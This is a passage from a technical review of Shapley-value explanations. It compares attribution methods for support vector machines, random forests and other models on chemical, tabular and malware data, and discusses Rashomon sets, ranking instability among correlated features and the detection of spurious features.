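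The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. By its description of the patterns, a forest of the "present or absent" type has one correlation above 0.5 and one below −0.5, so their absolute values add up to more than 1. A support vector machine of the "only present" type has two correlations above 0.5, which also add up to more than 1. But the stated rule assigns sums above 1 to "present and absent" for both methods. If this is only a wording error, the counts are unaffected. If Siemers and Bajorath applied the rule as printed, the labels are reversed, and the two pairs in the last row of the table share the middle pattern after all.

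The scores of individual features showed a similar contrast. Siemers and Bajorath listed the 15 most important present and the 15 most important absent features for each class. In the forests, 13 of the present features listed for one class were also among the absent features listed for the other. The forests thus used mostly the same substructures as evidence for one class when present and for the other when absent. In the support vector machines, only six or seven features overlapped in this way. The support vector machines' present features gained importance as the training sets grew to medium size, while their absent features contributed little or nothing to correct predictions at any size.

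### Opposition that comes from the scoring rule

Some of this contrast follows from SVETA's definition, under which an absent feature can only lower the similarity to a support vector. The deduction per feature is proportional to the number of features the instance and the support vector share. It therefore tends to be largest for support vectors that resemble the instance, most of which belong to the same class as the instance.

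Suppose a machine has one support vector for each class, with equal weights and no constant. Each support vector has 50 features, and so does the instance. The instance shares 25 features with the support vector of its own class and 5 with the other. SVETA's formulas give:

| | Own class | Other class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto similarity | 0.333 | 0.053 | 0.281 |
| Total for present features | 0.773 | 0.157 | 0.616 |
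| Total for absent features | −0.439 | −0.104 | −0.335 |

The support vector machine classifies the instance correctly because the instance is more similar to its own class. However, the absent features contribute 0.335 against the correct class, more than half of what the present features contribute in its favor. In this setting, the deduction for absent features shrinks only when the instance and the support vector become nearly identical.

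For the same machine and instance, a baseline game can reverse the sign of the absent features' combined score. Suppose the reference input is the other class's support vector, and the two support vectors share no features except those the instance also has. An absent feature can then get a nonzero score only if the reference has it. Changing such a feature from 1 to 0 makes the input less similar to the other class and, if anything, more similar to the correct class. Every absent feature therefore gets a positive score or 0, and together they support the correct class.

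This example shows that absent features can be expected to oppose the correct class under SVETA, even in a simple machine that classifies by overall similarity. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of how support vector machines learn, although the example does not prove that the opposition in the 21 pairs came entirely from SVETA.

### Ligands of the adenosine A3 receptor

Mastropietro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an RBF kernel. They used 287 compounds that bind to a protein, the adenosine A3 receptor, and 287 random compounds from ChEMBL that served as inactive examples. The fingerprint had 5,487 positions, one for each substructure. They trained on half the compounds and tested on the other half. The support vector machine classified 93% of the test compounds correctly and a forest of 500 trees 92%, a difference of about three compounds.

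Mastropietro and colleagues computed exact Shapley values with SVERAD for the support vector machine, in log odds, and with TreeExplainer for the forest, in probabilities. The table shows the average totals of these values for correctly predicted compounds. Adding the starting value, which they call the expected value, gives the average outputs.

| | Support vector machine (log odds) | Random forest (probability) |
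|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.61 | 0.49 |
| Active compounds: present features | 11.65 | 0.51 |
| Active compounds: absent features | −1.79 | −0.07 |
| Active compounds: output | 5.25 | 0.93 |
| Random compounds: present features | 1.46 | 0.018 |
| Random compounds: absent features | −0.008 | −0.40 |
| Random compounds: output | −3.16 | 0.11 |

For active compounds, present features account for the prediction in both models, and absent ones slightly oppose it. For random compounds, the forest's prediction of "inactive" comes almost entirely from absent features, which lower the probability of activity by 0.40. In the support vector machine, the feature contributions for random compounds add up to about +1.45, which favors "active". The output is negative only because the starting value is −4.61, equivalent to about a 1% probability of activity.

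Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that explaining the machine's correct predictions of inactivity requires the starting value, which comes from the machine's constant term. This value is the output for an impossible instance with no similarity to any support vector, but it is more useful to interpret it as the output for a compound equally similar to all of them. Standard training gives the support vectors of the two classes equal total weight, so for such a compound the contributions of the active and random support vectors cancel, leaving only the constant. In effect, the machine classifies a compound as inactive unless it resembles the active support vectors clearly more than the random ones.

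This also explains why absent features contribute so little in random compounds. A random compound is about equally unlike most support vectors, so the scores it gets for lacking their features are similar in size and opposite in sign, and nearly cancel.

The machine and the forest explain inactive predictions differently largely because their scores start from different values, so the difference does not mean that the machine ignores the features of random compounds. The machine's average output is about 1.05 in log odds if active and random compounds count equally. If its scores started from this average, the feature scores of a typical random compound would have to total about −4.2, because the output for that compound is −3.16. The features would then account for the prediction of "inactive", as they do in the forest. The forest's starting value of 0.49 is close to its own average output.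 If its scores started from 0.01 instead, the features of random compounds would count towards "active" in the forest too, with a total of about +0.10.

### The model or the game

Mastropietro and colleagues correlated the scores from SVERAD and TreeExplainer across features. The median correlation for the test compounds was −0.04, so they concluded that different features determined the two models' predictions. They also noted that the different outputs, log odds and probability, limit how far the scores can agree.

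Their other results suggest another explanation. They applied KernelSHAP to both models, which gives four sets of scores and six comparisons:

| Scores compared | What differs | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forest: TreeExplainer and KernelSHAP | Exact or estimated | 0.994 |
| KernelSHAP on the machine, TreeExplainer on the forest | Model, exact or estimated | 0.758 |
| KernelSHAP on both | Model | 0.750 |
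| Machine: SVERAD and KernelSHAP | Game, exact or estimated | 0.120 |
| SVERAD on the machine, KernelSHAP on the forest | Model, game, exact or estimated | −0.010 |
| SVERAD on the machine, TreeExplainer on the forest | Model and game | −0.040 |

In this experiment, TreeExplainer and KernelSHAP both used the marginal game, with training compounds as background, while SVERAD uses its own game. The correlation of 0.120 is between two sets of scores for the same trained model, so none of that disagreement can come from a difference between models. KernelSHAP scores for the two models have a correlation of 0.750. Changing the game thus has a much larger effect than changing the model, so a correlation of −0.04 between scores from different games is weak evidence about whether the models use different features.

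Sampling error in KernelSHAP's scores for the support vector machine probably lowers the 0.120 somewhat. But those scores correlate at 0.758 with the exact scores for the forest, which they would not do if they were mostly noise. They must reflect something that the two models, or at least the two games, have in common.

That common element may be modest, however. The correlations cover all 5,487 features, most of which are absent from any given compound and have scores near 0. Suppose a compound has 50 present features, all absent features score exactly 0, and the scores of the present features have a standard deviation of half their mean in both models. The correlation across all features would then be about 0.80, even if the two models' scores for the present features were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.75 can therefore arise merely because both models score present features higher than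 absent ones, so it does not show that they rank the present features similarly.

A cleaner comparison would score both models with exact Shapley values for the same game and background, which QuadraSHAP makes possible. Mohammadi and colleagues ran it on text classifiers with an RBF kernel and 5,000 features, using the game that sets left-out factors to 1. It took between 0.4 and 5 seconds per text on a graphics processor, with a guaranteed error below one in a million apart from rounding. The marginal game multiplies the work by the number of background rows, so 100 rows would take minutes per compound. Even with exact values, the two models' outputs would still be on different scales.

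### Four models and two methods for each

In 2025, Lamens and Bajorath extended the test to ten proteins, each with between 1,305 and 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of random ones. They trained random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines with RBF and Tanimoto kernels. All four were accurate, with median MCC values of about 0.95. They then scored each model's features with KernelSHAP and with a method made for that type of model: the marginal version of TreeExplainer for random forests, SVERAD for the RBF kernel, SVETA for the Tanimoto kernel, and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, for neural networks.

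The role of absent features in the support vector machines depended on the method:

| Model and method | Absent features in active compounds | Absent features in inactive compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, both methods | Mostly marginal | Support the correct class |
| RBF machine, SVERAD | Oppose it slightly | Support it marginally |
| RBF machine, KernelSHAP | Support it | Support it |
| Tanimoto machine, SVETA | Oppose it | Oppose it |
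| Tanimoto machine, KernelSHAP | Support it | Support it |

Replacing SVETA with KernelSHAP on the same Tanimoto machine changes the absent features from opposing the correct class to supporting it. This is the strongest evidence that the contrast Siemers and Bajorath found in 2023 depends partly on the scoring method. When KernelSHAP scores both types of model, the comparison with the forests is reversed. Absent features contribute to correct predictions in both classes for the support vector machines, but mainly in the inactive class for the forests. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the 2023 study had a different task, separating two groups of active compounds.

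The correlations lead to a similar conclusion. Across all features, KernelSHAP's scores for the two kinds of support vector machine correlated at 0.94 with each other and at 0.74 and 0.76 with its scores for the neural network, but correlations between the model-specific methods were generally low or absent. KernelSHAP and TreeExplainer scores correlated at 0.97 for the forests, the only model for which KernelSHAP and the model-specific method gave much the same explanation. Most correlations were low when Lamens and Bajorath considered present or absent features alone, which is consistent with the suspicion that the contrast between the two groups inflates the overall figures.

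The methods also differ in how widely they spread credit, measured for each compound by the share of features needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute scores. TreeExplainer needed at most 10% of the features and KernelSHAP less than 20%, but SVERAD and SVETA needed about 60%. The difference is probably due to how the scores are defined. In the marginal game, a feature that is absent from the instance and from every background row gets 0, while SVERAD and SVETA usually give a nonzero score, however small, to every absent feature that occurs in any support vector.

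Another test compared each feature's score with the change in the model's output when the feature's bit is flipped from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This test, which does not use a Shapley game, gives the exact methods some support. For absent features in active compounds, SVERAD and SVETA scores correlated strongly with these changes, and KernelSHAP scores less so. For absent features in inactive compounds, the correlation was low for the model-specific methods, and there was none for KernelSHAP. SVERAD did poorly on present features in inactive compounds, where its correlations ranged from positive to negative.

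Flipping one bit at a time misses redundant features. It also cannot show whether absent features as a group support or oppose a prediction, because the test measures a correlation, which does not change when the same amount is added to every score. In a fingerprint with 2,048 positions, adding 0.001 to the score of each of 2,000 absent features raises their total by 2 without affecting the test result.

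KernelSHAP's scores for absent features also varied more from compound to compound than those of the model-specific methods. For the forests, where TreeExplainer computes Shapley values for the same kind of game, sampling error probably explains much of this extra variation. Sampling error matters less for the totals because errors can cancel, and the two methods gave similar totals for the forests.

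Finally, Lamens and Bajorath removed features in order of increasing importance and retrained the models on the rest. Accuracy stayed stable until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features were gone, and the models were still moderately accurate with the remaining 50 or so. Removing features at random reduced accuracy much more. The rankings from KernelSHAP and the model-specific methods did about equally well. All the methods can therefore find features that are useful for the task. But a retrained model can learn to use whatever features remain, so this test does not show which ones the original model used.

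Lamens and Bajorath conclude that no single method should take priority and recommend using a model-agnostic and a model-specific method side by side. They suspect that the random sampling in the approximations and their limited convergence contribute to the disagreement. Their results show that two common ways of explaining the same accurate model can disagree even about whether absent features count for or against a prediction. The results do not show which explanation is better, or how much disagreement would remain if every method computed exact Shapley values for the same game.

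### Similar drawings from different scores

The two models in the 2023 study agreed more closely when their scores were mapped onto the compounds' atoms than when the scores were compared numerically. Siemers and Bajorath coloured each atom by the sum of the scores of all present features that contain it, using compounds that the models classified correctly only after training on more data. The highlighted atoms formed coherent substructures that largely overlapped between the forests and the support vector machines. Mastropietro and colleagues also found very similar substructures in active A3 ligands.

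Adding up scores by atom is useful to chemists, who think in substructures rather than fingerprint positions. It also suggests that some numerical disagreement is harmless. Neighbouring atoms produce overlapping features, so two models can have high scores for different features and still highlight the same part of a molecule. But adding up the scores can also hide real differences between models. The drawings leave out absent features, where the two sets of scores differed most, and both papers judged the overlap by eye on example compounds.

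The agreement did not extend to all support vector machines. In *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations for chemical compound predictions*, Roth and Bajorath (2024) compared models with Tanimoto, RBF, polynomial and sigmoid kernels. All four reached an accuracy of at least 0.95 and an MCC of at least 0.90, but their exact Shapley values showed only limited correlation. For a given pair of kernels, the correlation could also differ considerably between present and absent features. When they mapped the scores onto a correctly predicted compound, the highlighted substructures differed between kernels, and the same substructure sometimes had opposite signs. The accompanying article, *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution*, concludes that such differences complicate both numerical and graphical explanations.

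Changing the kernel changes the trained model, but it can also change the game used to compute the Shapley values, as it does between SVETA and SVERAD. In the 2025 comparison, the KernelSHAP scores of the Tanimoto and RBF machines had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that the two models may be much more alike than their exact scores imply. The polynomial and sigmoid kernels have not been compared under a common game.

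## What differing attributions show about equally accurate models

Many of the chemical comparisons changed both the model and the scoring method. If two equally accurate models get different scores under the same method, the models themselves must differ. An auditor then needs to know whether the difference matters for how people will use the models or is only an accident of training.

The Rashomon set gives "equally accurate" a definition. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, which measures its errors on some dataset, and let f* be the best model available. For a tolerance ε, the set is

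$$R_\varepsilon=\{f : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Models count as equally accurate based only on their total loss, so two such models can make their errors on different instances. Some studies therefore compare attribution scores only on instances where the models make the same prediction.

### Three causes of different scores

One cause is redundancy. If several features carry nearly the same information, models can rely on different ones and lose little or no accuracy. In the copied-feature example, a classifier that reads x₁ and one that reads its copy x₂ agree on every instance in the data, but the marginal scores of the two features are swapped.

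Attributions can also differ because two models that give the same outputs on all realistic inputs differ on impossible ones. This affects their scores in the baseline and marginal games but not in the conditional game. If the redundant features are exact copies, this cause and redundancy are the same, because the two classifiers differ only on impossible inputs. If the features are merely correlated, the classifiers also differ on some real inputs.

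The remaining cause of differing attributions is chance in training. Many algorithms draw random rows, features or starting weights, so training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different models. When several features are redundant, the one a model relies on often depends on chance. The attributions of a forest and a neural network may therefore differ no more than those of two neural networks.

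### Trees and linear models

Thackshanaramana (2026) argues in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that the kind of model matters more than chance. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that one kind of model can represent. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score depends only on its own weight, value and mean. A tree can use a feature differently depending on another feature's value, so its scores can reflect interactions that a linear model cannot represent.

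The study used 24 public datasets with 4 to 856 features. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, Thackshanaramana trained a logistic regression and four tree-based models with default settings. The tree-based models were a random forest and three forms of gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Average test accuracy was 0.792 for logistic regression and between 0.818 and 0.827 for the tree-based models.

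All five models predicted the same label for about 68% of the test instances. For each of these, Thackshanaramana compared the models' feature rankings in pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. This gave 93,510 comparisons.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two forms of gradient boosting | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 0.59 to 0.61 |
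| Logistic regression and a tree-based model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Overall, 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The disagreement extended to the most important features. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models had different sets of top three features, and in 8.0% the sets had no feature in common.

One of the datasets contains census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. For 200 people for whom XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, and logistic regression made the same prediction, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who looks for sex among the top features would flag only the logistic regression. But the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife",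 so the XGBoost model may get much of the same information from it.

The study shows that models can agree on a label and have very different feature rankings. It gives weaker evidence that the hypothesis class causes the difference, partly because the explainer changed with the class. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, without stating the background data or the output scale. KernelSHAP's sampling error was small, but the two explainers may have computed Shapley values for different games. A check on five datasets used LIME for every model. The mean correlation was 0.658 between tree-based models and 0.580 between a tree-based model and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078. With SHAP, the gap on the full set of datasets was 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which would make different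 models look more alike. Another possible explanation is that using two explainers widened the SHAP gap.

The study's control for chance is also unconvincing. On 20 datasets, with identical training data, attributions from XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, while those from XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana concludes that chance explains none of the gap. More likely, the seed had no effect, because XGBoost by default uses all rows and features for every tree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that 50 models trained this way had identical rankings whatever the seed.

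Neural networks fit the explanation badly. In a further comparison, the mean correlation was 0.827 between two linear models and 0.717 between two tree-based models, but only 0.552 between two neural networks, hardly more than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana suspects that random starting weights are the cause and counts the result as a limitation.

Agreement on labels is also a weak condition. Consider two linear classifiers that assign the positive label if their score is above 0:

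$$f_A=2x_1+x_2-0.5,\qquad f_B=x_1+2x_2-0.5$$

Both classifiers assign the positive label unless both features are absent, so their labels agree on every possible input. With a zero baseline, the exact Shapley values at (1, 1) are 2 and 1 for the first classifier and 1 and 2 for the second. They rank the features in opposite orders even though they belong to the same model class and neither contains an interaction. Accuracy cannot distinguish them, but a loss that uses probabilities could, because their probabilities differ.

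Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. One step assumes that if two tree-based models converge to agreement on all real data, their SHAP values also converge to the same values. This is true for the conditional game if the models' outputs agree, but not for the games that TreeExplainer computes. For example, a tree that tests x₁ and a tree that tests an exact copy of x₁ agree on any amount of data, but their scores remain opposite.

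### No single ranking for interchangeable features

Caraker and colleagues start from features like these. They consider rankings by global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many instances, and define three properties that one might want a ranking to have:

- Faithful: if a model's attributions give feature j more than feature k, the ranking for that model places j above k.
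- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model, however training turned out.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with the efficiency axiom, which some texts also call completeness.)

Their theorem concerns groups of collinear (strongly correlated) features. If, for any two features in a group, the first has a larger attribution than the second in some model and a smaller one in another, then no ranking can have all three properties.

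To prove this, suppose that feature j has the larger attribution in model f and feature k has the larger attribution in model f′. A complete ranking must place one of them higher, say j. If the ranking is stable, j is also above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must place k above j, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful. The classifier that reads x₁ and the one that reads its copy x₂ are such a pair of models, so ranking either feature first is wrong for one of them.

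Caraker and colleagues also explain why such pairs should be common. If exchanging two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, any model that gives them unequal attributions can be paired with a copy that has the two inputs swapped. The copy has the same expected loss, but the two attributions are exchanged.

This swap does not require the features to be correlated. Correlation matters because it makes unequal attributions cheap. Take the best-fitting linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, then raise the weight of one by δ and lower the weight of the other by δ. Every prediction changes by δ(xⱼ − xₖ), and the mean squared error rises by

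$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j-x_k)=2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

Changing the weights of two features from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 raises the error by 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, by 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98, and not at all if they are identical. A Rashomon set with a small tolerance therefore contains models that divide credit very differently between strongly correlated features.

The theorem nearly restates its assumption, since a single ranking cannot match two models that rank the features differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that it does not imply that any model's own Shapley values are wrong. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking.

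They measured this with XGBoost on a breast cancer dataset of 569 samples and 30 features, many of which describe the size of cell nuclei. Across 50 models, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean that their order was random. "Mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82, changed order only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. On a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, again because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. A ranking is unreliable only if features are both correlated and similarly important.

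In a survey of 77 public datasets with 20 XGBoost models each, 52 datasets (68%) had at least one correlated pair of features with a flip rate above 10%. Datasets with many features can meet this criterion easily because they can have hundreds of correlated pairs, and the unstable features did not have to be important. The 68% therefore does not show that the top of the ranking is unreliable in two-thirds of datasets.

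### Averaging and reporting ties

The proposed solution, a method called DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models independently, averages each feature's global importance over them, and reports a tie for features it cannot separate. Averaging the marginal scores of the two copied-feature classifiers at the instance (1, 1) gives 0.25 for both x₁ and x₂, which in this example equals their conditional scores under either classifier.

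A finite number of models almost never produces an exact tie, so Caraker and colleagues add a statistical test. For M models, let D̄ be the average difference between the attributions of two features and s its standard deviation across models. The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

and a value below 1.96 means that the models do not establish an order. They recommend at least 25 models, but this can be too few. For the two breast cancer features, averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The reported rate of 0 for averages over 50 is probably an artefact, since only 50 models existed and every average would have used all of them. Their own formula puts the number needed for a flip rate of 5% at about 120.

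Random forests should need less averaging than gradient boosting. In boosting, once a tree has used one of two correlated features, the other has less error left to explain, so the feature used first tends to keep its lead. A forest's trees do not depend on one another in this way, and the credit evens out as the number of trees grows. For boosting with a correlation of 0.9, an idealised calculation predicts that trees will use the leading feature 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

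The average describes a training procedure. If an organisation deploys only the classifier that reads x₁, giving x₂ an equal score is wrong for that classifier in the marginal game. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the model's own SHAP values when debugging a deployed model, with a warning that they are unstable.

### Choosing a model by its attributions

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should expose differences between models so that people can choose among them on grounds other than accuracy. They propose that models that reach similar predictions by different mechanisms should get different explanations ("model relativism"), and that an explanation should not depend on a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs ("on-manifold evaluation").

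AXE judges an explanation by trying to predict the model's output from only the features that the explanation ranks highest. It bases the prediction on the model's outputs for the most similar instances in the dataset, so it never runs the model on artificial inputs.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on classifiers like those of Slack and others, which behave differently on artificial inputs to hide discrimination by race or gender. The ten test cases came from one dataset on credit and two on crime. For each case, they constructed a correct explanation, which named the protected feature, and one or two false ones, which named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven cases, respectively. The experiment tested ways of judging explanations, and does not show that Shapley values can distinguish the models.

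The two principles conflict when features are exact copies of each other. For the classifier that uses x₁, an explanation that names x₂ also gets a perfect AXE score, because x₂ predicts every output in the data. Model relativism requires different explanations for the two classifiers, but no method limited to realistic inputs can provide them.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) examines whether differences in attribution correspond to differences in behaviour. Metamorphic testing checks whether several of a program's outputs are related as they should be, and is used when nobody knows the correct output for a single input.

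Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two regression tasks, predicting California house values and red wine quality ratings. They kept the models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 for housing, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine, all boosted trees or averages of independent trees. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount. The table shows how often SHAP's scores violated each expected relation.

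| Expected relation | Housing | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more strongly to its own than the other model does | 76% | 66% |
| Shifting a feature with a score near 0 has almost no effect | 33% | 28% |
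| The scores of the top two features are in proportion to the effects of shifting them | 51% | 70% |

The third relation matters most for choosing a model. Two models had different top features in only 10% of the comparisons for housing and 12% for wine, and when they did, their responses to the shifts seldom matched the difference. The relation requires two comparisons to hold, so it would fail 75% of the time if each were decided by a coin toss, which is about as often as it did fail. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explainer.

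A Shapley value and a fixed shift measure different things, so the violations do not prove that the scores are wrong. Suppose a linear model has weights of 5 and 1, and an instance exceeds the feature means by 0.1 and 1. The exact marginal scores are 0.5 and 1, so feature 2 ranks first, although shifting feature 1 changes the output five times as much as shifting feature 2 by the same amount. Still, different top features alone do not show that two models will respond differently to a change in those features.

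LIME gave different top features in only 3% of the comparisons for housing and in fewer than 1% for wine. This could mean that one feature dominates in every model, or that LIME's linear approximations hide differences between the models. When only one explainer is used, agreement between explanations is as hard to interpret as disagreement.

### Conclusions about a model and about the world

Whether instability matters depends on what the conclusion is about. When an auditor examines one deployed model, the scores describe that model, and they are not wrong just because retraining could change them. If the classifier that reads x₁ and the one that reads x₂ are both available, and someone expects one of the features to become unreliable, the different marginal scores are a good reason to prefer the classifier that reads the other feature.

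A medical researcher who wants to know whether the perimeter or the area of cell nuclei matters more for diagnosis cannot rely on the ranking from one model. With a flip rate of 48%, another training run could easily reverse that ranking. The models support the claim that these two measurements of nuclear size together help to predict the diagnosis, but not a claim about which matters more. A larger or more varied dataset, or an experiment that changes one without the other, might separate their effects.

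Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the most important reason for the refusal depended on the model. Each reason can correctly describe the model that produced it, but it misleads if the lender presents it as a fact about the applicant that any sound model would have identified.

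Caraker and colleagues also claim that an audit for reliance on a protected characteristic can be no better than a coin toss if the suspected proxy is collinear with an equally important, harmless feature. This applies when auditors judge the training procedure from a single model. Two auditors who compute exact Shapley values for the same deployed model, using the same game, get the same scores.

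### Controls for a comparison

An auditor can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if the game is the same for both. In the chemical comparisons, changing the game for one support vector machine altered the scores more than replacing the machine with a random forest. Computing both the marginal and the conditional game for each model can help identify the cause of a difference. If the conditional scores differ, the models' outputs differ on realistic inputs. If only the marginal scores differ, the difference comes from inputs that the data do not contain, as when the models use different exact copies of a feature. In practice, errors in estimating the conditional distributions limit this test.

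The models being compared should also share the same background data and explained instances. Caraker and colleagues scored one neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, each time with a different random background of 50 rows. Of the 435 pairs of features, 11% had a flip rate above 10%. With 200 rows, 4% did. Across 20 networks with different starting weights, 87% did, so most of the instability across networks came from the models. In their XGBoost experiment, 37% of pairs were unstable when each model had its own train-test split, but only 23% were when all models shared one.

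The output scale also needs care, especially when comparing boosted trees with random forests. Comparing feature rankings removes the difference in units, but a change of scale can still change the order of features that interact.

Finally, the auditor should train each kind of model several times and compare the differences in scores between kinds with the differences within each kind. Changing the seed is useful only if the algorithm uses it, so the auditor should check that the retrained models are not identical. Training on different samples of the data also shows how much the scores depend on which instances were available.

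Agreement can vary from one instance to the next. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models for a single instance. The fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when their average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana chose these thresholds using the same datasets, so an auditor would need to check them on new data before using them to decide which explanations to report.

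## Whether the scores reveal reliance on spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the available data but not when circumstances differ. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) cites several cases from image recognition. A classifier can label an animal a husky or a wolf based on snow in the background, and other classifiers have relied on water in the picture or on a source tag instead of the object itself.

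An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a spurious feature has to find out whether the classifier uses the feature and whether the feature is spurious. Whether someone looking at the scores would notice the problem is a separate question. Shapley values directly address only whether the classifier uses the feature.

Shapley values cannot show that a feature is spurious, because the baseline, marginal and conditional games do not use labels. Suppose wolves always stand in snow in one region but live in green forests in another. The same classifier, pictures and background data give the same scores in both regions, although relying on snow is harmless in the first and causes errors in the second. The auditor has to learn about this difference from a subject expert or from data collected elsewhere.

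A correct score can also go unnoticed if the signal is spread thinly over many features, and some signals are not features at all.

### When a spurious feature agrees with a genuine one

Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one each match the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The label and both features each equal 1 in half of instances. One classifier outputs the genuine feature, and another outputs the spurious one. Both classifiers are 90% accurate, and the two features agree in 82% of instances. The table gives the exact score of the spurious feature under each classifier.

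| Game | Instance | Classifier reads the genuine feature | Classifier reads the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Both features present | 0 | 1 |
| Zero baseline | Only the genuine one present | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | Both features present | 0 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | Only the genuine one present | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | Both features present | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Conditional | Only the genuine one present | −0.16 | −0.66 |

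The marginal game distinguishes the two classifiers in every instance. A nonzero exact marginal score proves that changing the feature changes the output for at least one of the inputs in the calculation, though that input may be unrealistic. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature, because opposite effects can cancel and because every background row may have the same value for that feature as the instance. With KernelSHAP, sampling error alone can produce a nonzero score.

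The zero baseline also identifies the classifier that uses the spurious feature, but only on inputs that contain the feature, so it misses any reliance on a feature's absence.

In the conditional game, the spurious feature gets a score even if the classifier ignores it. When both features are present, its scores under the two classifiers differ by only 0.18, which is the proportion of instances in which the features disagree. If the features always agreed, the difference would be zero, as it is for a copied feature. When only the genuine feature is present, the scores differ by 0.5. An auditor who uses the conditional game should therefore look for instances in which the suspect and genuine features disagree.

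The conditional game has one advantage here because it lets an auditor add a player that the classifier never receives as an input, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, and see how much it reveals about the output. In the marginal game, such a player always gets a score of 0.

### The case against SHAP in malware detection

Security analysts use SHAP to check whether a malware detector has learned malicious behaviour or an accidental pattern in its dataset. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) argues that the scores alone cannot show which it has learned, because they explain a chosen game and not the malware. The paper's detectors use static features of Windows programs, such as byte frequencies, text strings, headers and imported functions, which software can measure without running the file. Compressing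 a program changes many of these features at once, so they depend strongly on one another.

Their objection to the marginal game is the familiar one that it mixes parts of different files into inputs that no real program would produce. For the conditional game, they derive the score of a feature R that the classifier does not read. If the output is g(B) for some other feature B, and these two are the only players,

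$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

In the example above, this is ½(0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The sign can change with the data. If the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time in another dataset, it would agree with the genuine feature in 18% of instances, and its score would be −0.16 for the same classifier and instance. Mohseni and colleagues also prove that if m features each carry the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit that the feature the classifier uses would get alone.

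They tested this dilution on a public malware dataset, EMBER-2018, with two gradient boosting programs, LightGBM and XGBoost. Both detectors had an AUC of 0.990, so a random malicious file scored higher than a random harmless one 99% of the time. For LightGBM, they compared 20 features with and without an exact copy of each. The copies reduced the originals' total attribution from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% the formula predicts. In tests with up to 100 copies per feature group, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, as some groups lost more than 80% and others gained.

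The close match with the formula is weaker evidence than it looks. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but a fixed detector cannot use a column added after training. They attribute the XGBoost results to how XGBoost chooses among identical features when it builds its trees, which implies that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. A retrained detector may use a copy, and then even exact marginal scores would move credit to it. They also do not name the SHAP estimator, so the experiment cannot show which game caused the loss. Finally, they did not plant a spurious feature, since each copy carried the same information as its original.

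The dilution still matters in an audit. If ten columns carry the same spurious signal, each column's score may be too small to attract attention, so the auditor should add up their scores. Mohseni and colleagues recommend SHAP as a limited diagnostic, together with a stated data distribution and checks by people who know the field.

### Signals the auditor does not know about

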